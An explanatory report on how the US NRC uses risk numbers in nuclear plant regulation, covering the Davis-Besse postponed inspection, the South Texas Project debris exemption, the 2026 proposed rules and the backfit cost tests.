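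In the industry method that the NRC endorses, analysts calculate two measures for each component: the share of CDF that comes from accidents in which the component fails, and the factor by which CDF would increase if the component never worked. A share above 0.5% or a factor above 2 makes the component a candidate for high significance. The automatic pump in the example exceeds both thresholds. Accidents in which it fails account for 10⁻⁶ of the plant's CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, or 2.5%, and without the pump CDF would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 3.5 times as high.

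Both measures are relative to the plant's total risk, so the same pump can rank lower at a more dangerous plant. If it did the same job at a plant with a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁴, it would contribute only 0.33%, and its loss would raise CDF by a factor of 1.3. It would fall below both thresholds, even though it prevents just as many accidents there. Owners must also show that any total increase in CDF and LERF from relaxing the requirements is small, which provides an absolute check. A panel of experts from the plant reviews the sorting and considers defense in depth. The NRC generally treats equipment as highly significant unless there is compelling evidence that it is not.

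The same powers of ten appear in the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's inspection program for operating plants since 2000. When inspectors find that an owner has done something wrong that affects the reactor's safety, analysts estimate how much it added to the risk of core damage and give the finding a color:

| Color | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
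| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |

An owner normally corrects the cause of a green finding through the plant's own program, while findings of other colors lead to additional inspections. The NRC also assigns colors to findings on subjects such as security and emergency planning, but mostly by other criteria.

Suppose poor maintenance left the automatic pump unable to start for three months. During that time, the accidents it would have stopped add almost 10⁻⁴ a year to CDF. Over three months this comes to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is a yellow finding.

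An increase of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would be a white finding if it came from a mistake, yet the NRC might approve the same increase if the owner asked for it. The approved change adds more total risk, because it adds 3 × 10⁻⁶ every year, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ over 20 years, whereas the mistake ends when somebody corrects it. The difference in treatment is still defensible, because the NRC has examined the approved change against the other four principles, and a mistake may be a sign of other undiscovered problems.

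### The 2026 proposals

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to review and revise its regulations (Executive Order 14300). The NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would extend the use of risk numbers to changes that plant owners make without asking the NRC for approval.

Under the existing regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, owners may change a plant without prior approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria. One criterion is a "more than minimal" increase in the frequency of an accident, and another is a "more than minimal" increase in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. When the commissioners adopted this wording in 1999, they did not let owners use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to apply it. Under the proposal, owners could use PRA for these two criteria by showing that the frequencies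 of core damage and of a large early release hardly change. The PRA would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The owner would also have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins, and the other six criteria would still apply.

The alternative test measures something different from the criteria it would satisfy. The portable pump is four times as likely to fail as the automatic one, an increase that is hard to call minimal, but CDF rises by only 7.5%. If accidents that needed the pump began once in a million years instead of once in 10,000, CDF would rise by only 3 × 10⁻⁸, though the replacement would still be four times as likely to fail. The NRC argues that a very small increase in calculated risk does not undermine a plant's deterministic safety basis, and that using numbers would make decisions more consistent.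 That consistency is a real advantage over relying on a word like "minimal". But the owner would also decide whether the change preserved defense in depth, where the numbers are least useful and independent review matters most.

The proposal would also change the rules for the methods engineers use to calculate safety margins. An owner now generally needs approval for a new method unless it gives conservative or essentially unchanged results, or the NRC has already approved it for that use. The proposal would let owners change a method themselves if they check the credibility of their models under a program the NRC has approved for that method. The NRC reasons that the old methods are often less accurate than modern simulations, and that the need for approval discourages owners from adopting better ones. A more realistic method can also increase the calculated margin without any change to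 the plant, and an owner may then use some of that margin to justify another change.

The proposal would weaken the first principle too. Owners and applicants could deviate from the general design criteria, the NRC's basic requirements for a reactor's design, without an exemption. They could also propose risk-informed alternatives to many other prescriptive requirements.

*NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026) reported that the NRC was taking comments until August 31 and expected to issue the final rule in December.

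A second proposal followed in September. It would update how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, take a more risk-informed approach to earthquake design, and reduce routine reporting, according to gHale (2026) in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. It would also change which non-emergency events owners must report, which could affect future risk estimates because analysts use operating experience to estimate how often equipment fails. Comments were due November 9, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Neither proposal was final by late October, when the NRC completed a separate rule on using test data from other government departments. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, called that rule the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order.

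On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to scale back inspections under the Reactor Oversight Process. Together with earlier and planned changes, this cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, which cites better plant performance since 2000. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that the staff proposed cutting annual hours from 2,018 to 1,245. Better performance is a reasonable argument for fewer inspections, but with fewer hours, inspectors will probably find fewer problems even if plants are no safer. A drop in white or yellow findings would therefore be weaker evidence of good performance than it used to be.

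The changes also interact. Under the July proposal, the NRC would review fewer changes before owners made them, so it would depend more on inspectors to catch bad decisions afterward. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman questioning whether the agency had adequately evaluated the cumulative effect of its reforms, which, according to the letter, involved 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC already expects plant owners to track the cumulative effect of their own changes.

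## The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

In the fall of 2001, the NRC's staff suspected that Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had cracks that nobody could properly inspect without shutting down the plant. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the plant running until the next refueling. The staff used the five principles in Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued three years earlier, to decide whether the inspection could wait.

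### A draft order and a compromise

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse has a lid, or head, of carbon steel more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Dozens of tubes called nozzles pass through it, most of them to guide the control rods. Between November 2000 and April 2001, owners found cracked nozzles at four other reactors. Lengthwise cracks worried the NRC less because they would normally leak long before they caused an accident. But at two reactors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle. A crack that went all the way around could let the pressure eject the nozzle, and coolant would escape through the hole.

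In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. Ten met the deadline. The NRC gave an eleventh until January 19 because the reactor had already been shut down for part of the fall. FirstEnergy proposed to wait until the end of March to inspect the twelfth, Davis-Besse.

*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2002) reports that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks, and that the staff told FirstEnergy that Davis-Besse very probably had them too. On November 16, the director of the NRC's reactor office sent the agency's top manager a draft order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The director wrote that without a timely inspection there was no reasonable assurance of adequate protection.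 The agency's lawyers had no objection.

About 11 days later, an NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor 7°F cooler, keep backup safety systems available by limiting maintenance, and have a dedicated operator ready to respond to an accident. The staff met on November 28 to consider the offer, and three people still voted to issue the order. The manager in charge then asked instead whether a nozzle was likely to fail, or anything else serious was likely to happen, before February 16. Everyone agreed that neither was likely, and the NRC dropped the order.

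The second question was easier to answer in FirstEnergy's favor. The NRC staff estimated about a 1 in 500 chance that a nozzle would come out during the extra seven weeks. That is unlikely, but it does not follow that the NRC had reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

FirstEnergy shut the plant down on schedule and found cracks in five nozzles. In March, workers repairing them discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the head. They found it by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC's investigation. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water leaking through a crack had carried the acid onto the head, where it ate through the carbon steel over several years. Only the lining still held back the cooling water. It was not designed to do so, and it had bulged slightly and showed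 signs of cracking.

### Three verdicts on the five principles

The staff judged the plant against the five principles at least three times. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, describes the first assessment. The Inspector General describes the second, which the staff presented after accepting FirstEnergy's offer. The third is in a safety evaluation of December 2002, which the NRC (2004) summarized in its reply to GAO:

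| Principle | September 2001 | November 2001 | December 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Met | Not explicitly met | Met, because FirstEnergy's inspections followed the engineering code |
| Defense in depth | Not met | Not explicitly met | Met, because all three barriers to a release were intact |
| Safety margins | Not met | Not explicitly met | Met, because even the largest cracks found at such plants left considerable margin |
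| Small increase in risk | Not met | Met | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not explicitly met | Not addressed |

Under the guide, a change is supposed to satisfy all five principles, but in November the staff thought the plant definitely met only the one on the risk estimate. The staff seems to have revisited the principles only after making the decision. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, published a staff message proposing to discuss how the assessment had changed "since we are no longer issuing an order". GAO found no record that the discussion took place.

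The 2002 evaluation is weak evidence of what the staff thought in 2001. The NRC had promised it in December 2001 but wrote it a year later, after its own investigators noticed that it was missing. The finding on defense in depth is especially hard to accept because the staff had expected one of the three barriers, the reactor vessel and the rest of the cooling system, to be cracked and leaking.

### The risk estimate

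The staff estimated that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻² a year. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such an accident would damage the core, 2.7 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives the increase in core damage frequency (CDF):

(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

This increase would roughly double the plant's existing core damage frequency, which was between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. It is also more than five times the largest increase the NRC would normally consider, so GAO concluded that the NRC had exceeded its own limit.

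The NRC replied that GAO had mistaken an intermediate figure for the result. The plant would run for only seven weeks, so the staff multiplied the intermediate figure by that fraction of a year and got about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The staff had rounded seven weeks down to a tenth of a year. The exact fraction gives 7 × 10⁻⁶, and both results are within the limit. The NRC argued that without this step, running for seven weeks would appear as risky as running for a year.

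GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, answered that any risk looks acceptable if averaged over a long enough period. They compared the NRC to a driver who goes 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time, keeps the car in the garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10 miles an hour.

The NRC is right that the probability of 5 in a million measures how much risk the delay added, and a permanent change that the guide allows could add more than that in two years. But the guide's limits are for lasting changes and don't cover how intense a short-lived risk may be.

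The NRC's account of its reasoning in 2001 is less convincing. GAO found no sign that anyone had compared the averaged figure with the limit before February 2004. NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's (FENOC's) Bulletin*, a staff note drafted after the November 28 meeting, acknowledged that the increase could be "above the normally acceptable guidelines". The staff still judged that the public did not face undue risk, partly because the plant's large containment kept the estimated risk of an early release low. The staff is allowed to depart from the limits, but the NRC denied in 2004 that the staff had done so.

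The estimate also left out corrosion, which was a worse fault. The staff modeled only cracks that could eject a nozzle. They assumed that leaking coolant would flash to steam and leave dry boric acid, which does not corrode steel. No one had found anything but dry deposits at the six similar plants. The NRC told GAO that a risk assessment depends on complete and accurate information from the owner, and that it had understood FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head.

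GAO replied that the NRC already had much of the information it needed. Westinghouse had reported in 1987 that boric acid could corrode carbon steel by 0.4 inch a month, fast enough to get through the head in about a year and a half. In a 1994 memo, the NRC recognized that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head but dismissed the danger as at least six years away. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors knew that boric acid kept clogging air filters and that rust particles were turning up inside the containment. This evidence did not show that there was a hole in the head, but it was enough to justify including corrosion in the model or at least widening the uncertainty. The staff did no uncertainty analysis. GAO's consultants thought that one would have shown the estimate to be of questionable value.

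The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program later estimated the probability of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, about 110 times what the staff had estimated for a year of running with cracked nozzles. If the risk was spread evenly over the year, the probability of core damage during the seven-week delay was about 1 in 1,300 instead of 1 in 200,000.

Corrosion explains only part of the gap. Even if a loss of coolant had been certain, FirstEnergy's figure would have put the chance of core damage at 2.7 in 1,000, less than half the later estimate. The precursor analysis also counted weaknesses in the emergency cooling, including debris that could have clogged the sump from which the pumps draw water. The staff had therefore underestimated both the chance of an accident and the chance that it would damage the core.

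The NRC's chairman, writing for all the commissioners in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. Only one of the 24 cracks ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. The staff was thus right about the danger it had analyzed. GAO did not necessarily question the decision either, given what the NRC knew. The estimate was still a poor basis for the decision, because the staff had no good reason to think the estimate covered the main danger.

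### Guidance for a different kind of decision

The NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be unsafe. The only operating plant it had ordered to shut down was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep. A senior official told GAO that Davis-Besse was a "learning tool" and really the first time the agency had used its risk-informed process for an operational decision.

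When an owner requests a change under Regulatory Guide 1.174 and cannot show that the change satisfies the guide's principles, the NRC refuses and the plant stays as it was. At Davis-Besse, the reactor would keep running unless the NRC ordered a shutdown, so doubt about a principle weakened the case for the order rather than the owner's case.

The staff made the problem worse by requiring proof of a leak. The plant's license prohibited any leak through the reactor vessel, but the staff believed it needed direct evidence of one to order a shutdown on that ground, and it could get that evidence only by shutting the plant down. The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had informally adopted an unreasonably high burden of proof. Meserve replied that the draft order relied on a potentially hazardous condition, which required no such proof. That is a good legal answer, but it also means that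 the NRC could have issued the order.

The December 31 deadline was also hard to defend. The staff had chosen it to give owners time to arrange inspections, and the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be less safe in early January. The staff had no good answer, and there may not be one for a danger that grows gradually. The staff estimated that each extra week added only about 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. An owner can always argue that one more week adds little risk, so a deadline is useful even if the exact date is arbitrary.

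The NRC has been inconsistent about whether the guide applied. When NIRS criticized the decision under the five principles, the chairman replied that the guide was intended for permanent changes to a plant. In 2004 the NRC told GAO that the guide covered "decisions of this type" and that considering risk estimates alongside deterministic factors was a strength. GAO's criticism is well supported. The guide did not specify how officials should use the risk estimate, and one relied largely on it, another ignored it, and a third thought the data too poor to justify running the plant past December.

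### Cost

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC allowed the delay "in large part" to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The company's president had told the director of the reactor office that an early shutdown would be costly, and the director told investigators that the NRC should consider an owner's costs if safety was maintained. Reducing unnecessary regulatory burden was one of the agency's official goals. The commissioners unanimously rejected the finding. They said the NRC considers cost only after it has ensured adequate protection and pointed to the staff's unanimous second vote.

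Cost clearly influenced the date. FirstEnergy chose February 16 because it could not get replacement fuel sooner, not because an analysis of the cracks showed the plant would be safe until then. There was also a practical reason to wait, since an engineer believed the country had only two sets of the inspection equipment. It is much harder to establish whether cost changed the NRC staff's judgment of safety. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the Inspector General's conclusion, and the NRC had not documented the meeting where it made the decision.

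FirstEnergy's concessions are some evidence that the NRC was looking for a way to agree. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because running slightly cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow the cracks. The staff did value the dedicated operator, but later learned that the operator would have other duties. According to Meserve, the misunderstanding did not affect the risk assessment.

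### What the NRC changed

A task force under Arthur Howell, an NRC manager, investigated why the agency had missed the corrosion. Its report, Howell (2002), *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Lessons-Learned*, recommended improvements for both the NRC and the industry. From February 2003 the NRC required owners to examine reactor heads more thoroughly. It also trained inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion, told them to follow up problems that owners had left unresolved for years, and strengthened its rules for documenting decisions like the one at Davis-Besse. By March 2004 it had carried out fewer than half the recommendations. Because it lacked resources, it had indefinitely postponed a study of how to estimate the risk from deteriorating passive components such as the reactor head, which was the gap in the Davis-Besse estimate.

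The task force left the shutdown decision to the Inspector General. GAO recommended specific guidance for such decisions, including how much weight to give each factor and what quality of evidence to require. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should decide the rest. Fixed weights might be unworkable, because the quality of risk estimates varies so much from case to case. But the NRC could have specified who bears the burden of proof when only a shutdown can provide the evidence.

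The NRC also rejected GAO's proposal to assess each owner's safety culture, meaning how far the organization puts safety ahead of production. It considered such assessments subjective and too close to managing the plant. Yet it reviewed Davis-Besse's safety culture before letting the plant restart in March 2004, and it required annual independent assessments for five years.

The NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions while the reactor vessel head was corroding. Inspection hours across the industry fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, about as much as under the 2026 cuts.

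## Debris-clogged sumps at the South Texas Project

Davis-Besse was more dangerous than NRC staff had estimated, partly because debris could have clogged its emergency sump. Other pressurized-water reactors, which use high pressure to keep the water around the fuel from boiling, had the same weakness. In 2017 the NRC let the South Texas Project, a plant with two such reactors about 70 miles from Houston, resolve the problem partly by showing that the worst pipe breaks were very unlikely.

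### From a broken pipe to a clogged strainer

When a large pipe breaks, emergency pumps first send water to the reactor from a storage tank. The water runs out through the break and collects on the floor of the containment building. Once the tank is nearly empty, the pumps draw from a sump in the floor instead, and the same water may have to circulate for weeks.

The jet from the broken pipe can strip insulation from nearby pipes and equipment. Fine fibers then drift to the sump and settle on the strainers, the perforated metal screens that keep debris out of the pumps. Dust, paint particles and chemicals that form in the water add to the layer. If too little water gets through, the pumps fail and the reactor loses its cooling. Some fibers also pass through the strainers and can block the flow around the fuel.

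South Texas has three sets of emergency pumps, called trains, each with its own sump, but debris from a single break can reach all three sumps.

The NRC's staff had worried about debris since the 1970s, and strainers later clogged at several boiling-water reactors. In 1996 the agency opened Generic Safety Issue 191 to study the danger at pressurized-water reactors. In September 2004 it sent the owners of those reactors Generic Letter 2004-02, which asked them to evaluate whether debris could stop the recirculation of water and to fix any problem they found.

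### The cost of a deterministic proof

The emergency cooling regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, requires a plant to withstand a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The NRC acknowledges that this requirement applies regardless of how unlikely such a break is. The agency also interpreted the rule as requiring owners to account for the effects of debris.

This was difficult for South Texas, which had fiberglass on almost all of its insulated pipes and equipment. In 2006 and 2007 the plant's operator installed strainers with more than ten times the area of the old ones. In July 2008 it tested a full-size section of the new design with a scaled load of debris, equivalent to about 192 pounds of fine fiber in the plant. The strainer passed, but an earlier test with almost four times as much fiber had failed.

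*Generic Safety Issue 191*, the company's account of the project by Billings, Kaspar and Kee, explains why the successful test did not settle the matter. The company had assumed that a jet would destroy insulation within a zone measuring 7 times the diameter of the break. The accepted figure later rose to 17, which makes the zone's volume about 14 times as large. With the larger zone, a complete break in one of the main cooling loops could send about 400 pounds of fine fiber to the strainers.

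The company could have complied by replacing the insulation. According to the NRC's environmental assessment, *STP Nuclear Operating Company, South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017), this would have required removing an estimated 4,620 cubic feet of material from a radioactive area. The workers would have received a collective dose of 158 to 176 person-rem, on top of the plant's usual 90 or so. The company's cost estimates ranged from $43 million to $55 million.

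### A model with too many uncertainties

In 2010 the commissioners told the staff to consider risk-informed ways of closing the issue, and South Texas volunteered to be the pilot plant. Its engineers first tried to model the whole problem probabilistically. A program called CASA Grande simulated thousands of accidents, varying up to 50 quantities such as break size, the amount of debris and the time it took to reach the strainers. The engineers used these simulations to estimate the probability that the strainers or the core would clog. Wakefield, Mikschl and Johnson (2013), in *South Texas Project Risk-Informed GSI-191 Evaluation*, used the plant's PRA to calculate the resulting changes in CDF and LERF.

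The first estimates, in 2011, were very low, but the staff doubted the physics behind them. The engineers had left out chemical effects because earlier tests suggested they were negligible. They also needed a formula for how strongly a given mixture of debris would resist the flow of water, which depends on the type and amount of debris, the order in which it arrives and the speed of the water. Billings and colleagues concede that the testing needed to understand all this fully would have been "truly vast".

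By the end of 2014 the company had decided to change its method. The low result did not make the first model acceptable, because the staff had no adequate way to check the probabilities used to produce it.

### Risk over deterministic

The replacement, "risk over deterministic" or RoverD, used the 2008 strainer test as a dividing line. Any break that produced no more fine fiber than the test had covered could pass by the traditional deterministic method. The company assumed that every break beyond the line would damage the core. It applied the method in five steps:

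1. Set the limit at 191.78 pounds of fine fiber, the amount in the successful test.
2. Use CASA Grande to calculate how much fine fiber would reach the sump after breaks of different sizes and directions at each of about 628 locations.
3. At each location where a break could exceed the limit, find the smallest one that does. Treat every larger break there as core damage too, even if it points away from the insulation and produces less debris.
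4. Check that the fuel stays cool after the breaks that pass. The company could not show this for breaks wider than 16 inches in the hot legs, the pipes that carry heated water out of the reactor, so it counted all of those as core damage.
5. Add up the frequencies of the failing breaks to get the increase in CDF, and use the plant's PRA to find the increase in LERF.

Breaks at only 53 locations exceeded the limit. With two trains running, the smallest such break was 12.8 inches across, in a pipe connected to the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure.

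The method is conservative about the strainers. They had been shown to work at 192 pounds, and nobody had shown that they would fail at that amount. The company also used a high estimate of the chemicals that would form, and these chemicals caused about half the resistance in the test. RoverD made the formula for resistance unnecessary, and about half of the staff's 300 or more earlier questions no longer applied.

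The test included a type of insulation that the company later removed from the plant, but fewer paint particles than later calculations predicted. The staff accepted the company's argument that the extra insulation made up for the shortage of paint particles.

### How often pipes break

Breaks this large are too rare for counts to give a reliable frequency, so the company took its frequencies from NUREG-1829, an NRC study that combined expert judgments. The study gives frequencies for a whole plant, and the company had to divide them among individual welds. It assumed that a weld's chance of a break of a given size did not depend on the weld's type or condition.

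An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose breaks wider than 13 inches happen once in a million years at a plant with 80 welds large enough to have one. If 20 of those welds are close enough to insulation to overload the strainers, and all 80 are equally likely to break, the increase in CDF is

(20 ÷ 80) × 10⁻⁶ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

If each of the 20 welds were ten times as likely to break as any other weld, the 20 would account for 77% of the breaks instead of 25%, and the increase would be 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. A factor of ten is realistic. Some researchers have proposed using a break frequency that much higher for welds between different metals, though the NRC has not endorsed their methods.

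The result also depends on how analysts average the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the frequency of a large break at 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million a year. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, about an eighth of that. If every such break damaged the core, the first figure would put the plant in the middle band of Regulatory Guide 1.174 and the second in the lowest.

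The arithmetic mean fits better with the NRC's practice of comparing mean risks with its goals, because it gives the mean that someone would hold if they thought each expert equally likely to be right. The objection is that one pessimistic expert can dominate it, and in the example the highest estimate supplies 91% of the total. The ACRS had repeatedly recommended presenting both, and the company did so.

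Billings and colleagues report these increases, without saying which average the final figures use:

| | First estimate, 2011 (per year) | Final application (per year) | Upper limit of the lowest band (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF | 4.96 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| LERF | 3.10 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |

The two methods gave similar answers, which is mildly reassuring, but both relied on CASA Grande and the same plant PRA.

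The NRC's *643rd Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2017), a transcript of the committee's discussion that May, describes the staff's own check. The staff assumed that, with two trains running, every break larger than 12.8 inches would damage the core, wherever it happened, so they did not have to decide how to divide the break frequency among the welds. The increase in CDF was higher than the company's figures but well within the guidelines, even with the arithmetic mean. The check still depended on the experts' estimate of how often large pipes break.

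That estimate left a large margin for error. If the experts had put the frequencies ten times too low, the company's final figure for CDF would rise to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which the NRC could still accept if the plant's total risk was low enough. The frequencies would have to be almost 70 times too low before the increase exceeded the most the agency would normally consider.

### Hardware behind the low numbers

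The new strainers contributed more to this result than any refinement of the calculation. One ACRS member, José March-Leuba, suggested that a break of one or two inches might have clogged the old strainers. Small breaks are much more frequent than large ones. Another member, John Stetkar, estimated that if every two-inch break damaged the core, CDF would rise by roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, twice the largest increase the NRC would normally consider.

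The very low LERF also depended on South Texas's fan coolers, which can remove heat from the containment even if all the sumps clog. Because of them, only about 1 in 400 of the additional core damage accidents would cause a large early release. Stetkar noted that at a plant without such coolers, core damage with clogged sumps would almost certainly lead to a large release. If those releases were early, the increase in LERF would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 3.75 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would move the request out of the lowest band.

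### The 2017 approval

On July 11, 2017, the NRC amended the plant's licenses and granted exemptions from four requirements. One was part of 10 CFR 50.46, and the other three were general design criteria for cooling the core, removing heat from the containment and cleaning its air. The exemption notice, *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017), explains that the design criteria do not forbid a risk-informed method. The company still needed exemptions because the agency had always interpreted the requirements as deterministic. The exemptions cover only debris from the breaks that RoverD counts as failures and from the large hot-leg breaks.

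The staff found that the plant satisfied all five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174. It concluded that the plant maintained defense in depth, with an appropriate balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects, redundant equipment, and sufficiently independent barriers. It judged the safety margins adequate because the strainers and related systems met engineering codes and the analysis used appropriate values. For monitoring, the company agreed to update its analysis every 48 months. If workers find more debris than the analysis allows, the company must take precautions immediately and correct the problem within 90 days.

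To grant the exemptions, the NRC also had to find that they presented no "undue risk". The staff reasoned that they met this test because the risk was consistent with the guide and with the commissioners' policies, including the safety goals. A numerical comparison helped to satisfy the verbal standard of adequate protection, despite the commissioners' 1990 instruction not to use the goals in specific licensing decisions. The inference is easier to defend at South Texas than it would have been at Davis-Besse, because the staff had also examined the other four principles in detail before deciding.

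The approval changed nothing in the plant. March-Leuba asked why the company needed permission for a change when the reactor was the same as before, and Lisa Regner, the NRC's project manager, agreed that "nothing has changed but the paperwork". The "increase" in risk was the difference between the real plant and an imaginary one in which debris caused no trouble. By approving the application, the NRC accepted an existing risk that the company could have reduced by replacing the insulation.

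The case for accepting it rests on a comparison of doses. If both reactors run for another 30 years, replacing the insulation would lower the chance of a core damage accident by about 9 in a million, based on a reduction of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for each reactor. To save as much dose as the workers would receive, the average accident would have to expose people to about 20 million person-rem, even though the containment would probably hold in most cases. If the risk estimate were 100 times too low, 200,000 person-rem would be enough. The company's argument is therefore strong unless the estimate is wildly wrong.

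The number was used only to decide whether the remaining breaks were rare enough to tolerate. Most of the breaks were on that list because of the strainer test, and engineers had to judge whether the test represented the plant. The staff had not resolved whether debris at the bottom of the core could keep boric acid from mixing with the water below, letting the acid concentrate and form solids around the fuel. They thought South Texas had too little debris in the core for this to happen, but had no data on how much it would take. They approved the application and expected the company to return with an analysis.

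The ACRS supported the approval. At the NRC's *Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2017) in October, Michael Corradini told the commissioners that the committee had found reasonable assurance that the plant's operation would not endanger the public. The committee also wanted future applicants to do the risk assessment more systematically.

### Other plants and the general rule

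Most owners did not need South Texas's method. By May 2017, 18 plants had closed the issue with approved deterministic models, and the owners of 28 reactors planned to do so after more testing. About ten other plants intended to follow South Texas. Vogtle in Georgia had already applied, and the NRC staff expected documents from at least one more plant within months.

Any plant can use the RoverD procedure without detailed PRA modeling (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018), but other plants may not get the same result as South Texas. They may have smaller strainers, no fan coolers or fewer sumps, and a plant whose strainers passed a test with less fiber would have to count more breaks as core damage.

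The NRC had planned to make such exemptions unnecessary. In 2012 its staff proposed a change to 10 CFR 50.46 that would let owners use risk information, case by case, to assess debris. The staff sent the commissioners a final version in March 2016, but they had not voted on it by May 2017, so South Texas had to ask for exemptions. The agency's July 2026 proposal would go further in one respect, by letting owners deviate from the general design criteria without an exemption. Three of the four South Texas exemptions were from those criteria. Removing the exemption step would probably save little work, because the staff spent most of its effort at South Texas on the technical case, which took 13 audits and more than 400 questions.

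## The dollar value of a person-rem and the test for new requirements

Replacing the insulation at South Texas would have exposed workers to radiation to protect the public from it, so both the harm and the benefit were measured in person-rem. Most safety improvements cost mainly money, so the NRC weighs them by assigning a dollar value to radiation dose. Its 2022 policy sets that value at $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. The agency uses this value to decide how far to go beyond adequate protection.

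### When cost may count

Under 10 CFR 50.109, *Backfitting*, the NRC must order any backfit that adequate protection requires, whatever it costs. It also needs no cost-benefit analysis when a plant does not comply with its license or the regulations, or when the agency defines or redefines what level of protection is adequate. In these cases cost can affect only the choice of method. If two designs would both provide adequate protection, the owner normally chooses between them, but the NRC may consider cost if it has to choose.

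The D.C. Circuit required this order of decisions in 1987, when it struck down the first version of the rule because the NRC could have read it as permission to consider cost when setting the level of adequate protection. The agency reissued the rule in 1988 with the exceptions written in. The commissioners can avoid the cost test by concluding that adequate protection now requires more than it used to. Because no number defines adequate protection, their own judgment and the courts are almost the only limits on how often they do this.

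Any other backfit must pass two tests. It must substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. The factors the NRC considers include the change in accident risk, the dose to workers, the cost of installation and lost production, and the danger that added complexity will create new problems. Because the first test applies before costs are weighed, a cheap change that slightly lowers the risk may fail it even if the change is worth far more than it costs. British regulators start closer to the opposite presumption, because an owner in Britain must make an improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

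### The safety-goal screen

The commissioners have said that "substantial" means "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree", which is still vague. They have set no threshold, and in 1993 they said the wording was flexible enough to allow qualitative arguments. For reactors, the staff usually relies on the safety goals instead. According to the NRC's history, if a proposal passes a screen in the agency's 1995 guidelines, the NRC treats the added protection as substantial and then considers the costs.

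The staff first estimates how much the proposal would lower the mean core damage frequency (CDF). A reduction of 10⁻⁴ a year or more is clearly substantial. For smaller reductions, the staff also considers the probability that, once the core is damaged, the containment will fail early or radioactive material will bypass it. A probability above 0.1 strengthens the case for going ahead. In some intermediate cases, managers decide whether the cost-benefit analysis is worth doing.

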